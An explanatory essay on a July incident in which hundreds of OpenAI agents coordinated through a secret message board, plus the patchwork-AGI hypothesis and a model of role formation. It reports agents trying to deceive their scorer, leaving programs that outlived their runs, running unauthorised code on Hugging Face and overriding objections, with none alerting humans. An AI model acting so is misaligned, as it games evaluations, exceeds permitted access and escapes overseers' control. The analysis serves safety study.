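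The agents' study of the scorer shows how they built on one another's notes. An agent can't normally see the scorer at work, because its run ends when it submits an answer. One agent suggested leaving behind a small program that would report to the board afterwards. Several agents near the end of their runs tried this, with many false alarms, and interest faded. Later the main coordinator read their reports and assigned agents to recruit new volunteers. About a dozen agents offered improvements to one volunteer's program, which sent back a small piece of information about the scorer after that run had ended, too late for the volunteer to benefit.

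The agents also developed rules for working together. They could claim ownership of a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Once, a file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent looked up how long the group had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. Another time, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead.

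### How many stayed out

Most of the agents in the evaluation never found the board. About 500 of those that did took no part in the attack, but many of them had finished before it began, so they didn't necessarily refuse. Wijk and colleagues give a better measure of participation. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started joined it, some perhaps only briefly.

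A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and left. Another agent asked the board whether it could e-mail the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after a veto. But objections rarely stopped the agents for long. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

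### What these agents had that a bare network lacks

The parts of this network were already agents before they made contact, and each could plan, write programs and test its ideas. About 95 per cent were copies of one internal OpenAI model, which probably helped them understand very terse messages. Their cooperation was unplanned, but OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training.

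An earlier message board supports this reading. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and OpenAI unknowingly erased them all when it rebuilt the affected system in early July. On 8 July agents started two new boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second didn't know about the first. Since the group re-formed so quickly after losing its records, its formation must have depended a lot on its members' dispositions.

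The agents also had similar goals. OpenAI scored each one separately, but a general method of deceiving the scorer would have helped any agent with an impossible task. Ninety-three per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Their similar goals may explain why they answered one another, while the agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another's questions. The comparison is loose, because the July agents were also unusually persistent and could run for days.

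Finally, the board gave the agents a shared written record. Notes outlasted the agents that wrote them, and one agent's discovery could redirect hundreds of others. But the record also preserved mistakes. Agents repeatedly warned one another about a check that didn't exist, and the group never found out that it could simply submit its flags.

Companies now often supply such ingredients on purpose. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, was "not so surprised" by the collaboration. Hugging Face hosts spaces where people can add their agents to a group that coordinates through a shared board.

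### One agent or many?

Nobody has formally applied Jørgensen and colleagues' test of collective agency to these agents, but the transcripts allow a rough attempt. It starts from the hypothesis that the whole group was one agent trying to deceive the scorer.

This predicts quite a lot of what the agents did. When a way into Hugging Face appeared, hundreds of agents dropped other projects within hours. For risky experiments, coordinators recruited agents with little budget left or little hope of passing, as a single planner would have. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's eleven main coordinators, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. By the next day another agent was coordinating those that remained.

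Other behaviour was less coordinated. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One accidentally impersonated another, and some then began signing their messages cryptographically. The agent that had suggested leaving a reporting program behind deleted its own just before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high. Another promised to sacrifice its run, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have given in only under pressure.

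The swarm therefore seems better described as many cooperating agents than as one, although for much of 11 July the difference was small. OpenAI says that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", which is an understatement. An experiment could test this by telling half the agents that they had already passed. If the group were one agent, that half would keep working for the rest, but if each agent cared mainly about its own score, most of that half would stop.

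### The patchwork hypothesis

Seven months before the incident, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that researchers should prepare for something similar on a larger scale. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their "patchwork" hypothesis is that AGI may first appear across a group of agents, none of which has such general ability alone.

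In one example, four agents produce a financial report. One finds news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. The fourth assigns these jobs and combines the results, so the group can produce the report even if no single agent could.

For this to grow into general intelligence, the agents would need complementary skills, common protocols for finding and talking to one another, and costs low enough to make delegation worthwhile. Tomašev and colleagues expect economics to favor this, because the strongest model is too expensive for most jobs. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up tasks. It might happen without a central coordinator. Since there may be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives, they suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems in many subjects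 that their members can't solve alone.

In the patchwork hypothesis, as in Vinge's scenario, a network could acquire new abilities without anyone intending it or noticing at once. But Vinge started with computers and their users and didn't specify a mechanism, while the patchwork hypothesis starts with capable agents and proposes delegation. People also have a smaller part, perhaps doing specialised or physical jobs while the agents set the objectives. The hypothesis requires only that the network match the breadth of human abilities, not that it be superhumanly intelligent or conscious.

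The July incident supports the idea that agents can organise themselves without an appointed coordinator. It provides less evidence about complementary skills, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model and differed mainly in their tasks, their budgets and what they had found out. They also all worked in computer security.

The hypothesis may also be wrong that a patchwork of agents will reach general ability first. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. Single agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If they keep improving at this rate, one model may reach general ability before a patchwork does.

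### When better coordination is enough

In July the agents' abilities and the message board both mattered, so the incident can't show what better connections would do by themselves. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, isolates the effect of better connections in a mathematical model. In the model, better coordination alone can tip a population into a division of labour, even though no agent has changed.

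Agents in the model meet in pairs, and each chooses to go or defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, for an average of 4. With no way to tell who should go, the agents end up choosing at random and average 2.5.

Each agent has a visible record, which is a fading summary of its past choices. When two agents meet, each gets a noisy signal of how their records differ, and the one that seems to have gone more often goes again. That choice is then added to its record, so a small chance difference can grow into a lasting role. Let x be the distance of an agent's record from the average. While x is small, it changes at the rate

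dx/dt = −γ(1 − Λ)x + random noise

where γ is the speed at which records fade. Λ is the "loop gain". For one kind of situation, and a convention of standard strength, it is

Λ = 2βη(1 − ρ) / (γσ)

Here β is how strongly choices affect the record, η is how well agents interpret the signal, and σ is the noise in the signal. The correlation ρ measures how similar the records of paired agents are. Differences fade if Λ is below 1, but if it is above 1 they grow until the population splits into agents that usually go and agents that usually defer.

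Suppose β equals γ, and η is 0.4, which is about right for an agent that looks at the signal once.

| Arrangement | σ | ρ | Λ | Do roles form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | No |
| Random pairs, clearer signal | 0.75 | 0 | 1.07 | Yes |
| Each agent meets its opposite | 1 | −1 | 1.60 | Yes |
| Each agent meets its like | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The agents are equally capable in every row, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the change. Vinge's idea lacked a mechanism by which improving a network could abruptly change what the whole does, and this provides one. But the change is only a division of labour, and the population doesn't acquire a goal of its own.

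Agents can also be too limited for this to work. The best pairing only doubles Λ, so at the noise level in the first row, roles never form if η is below 0.25. Puelma Touzel calls this limit an "irreducible cognitive floor". However, the limit is σγ/4β, so a clearer signal or a longer-lasting record would lower it.

The result depends on several assumptions. Agents must do better by taking different roles, which the game guarantees. Records must persist and be visible, and agents must act on what they see. The population is very large, and agents meet new partners each time instead of belonging to a fixed network. Conventions in the model can become stronger or weaker, but agents can't invent new ones. Puelma Touzel mentions agents that spontaneously use message boards as a possible real case. The July agents had persistent names and roles, but they also invented conventions and gave one another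 explicit orders, neither of which the model includes.

So far Puelma Touzel has only simulated agents that follow the model's own rules. A real test could put many copies of one language-model agent on a platform and gradually reduce the noise in the signal, changing nothing else. Before roles form, the variance of the agents' records should be

v = s² / (2γ(1 − Λ))

where s is the strength of the random noise in the records. The variance should therefore be twice its starting value when Λ reaches 0.5 and ten times that value at 0.9. With several kinds of situation, the variance in each should also predict which roles appear first. If stable roles formed well below the threshold, or the variance did not rise beforehand, the model would be wrong about those agents.
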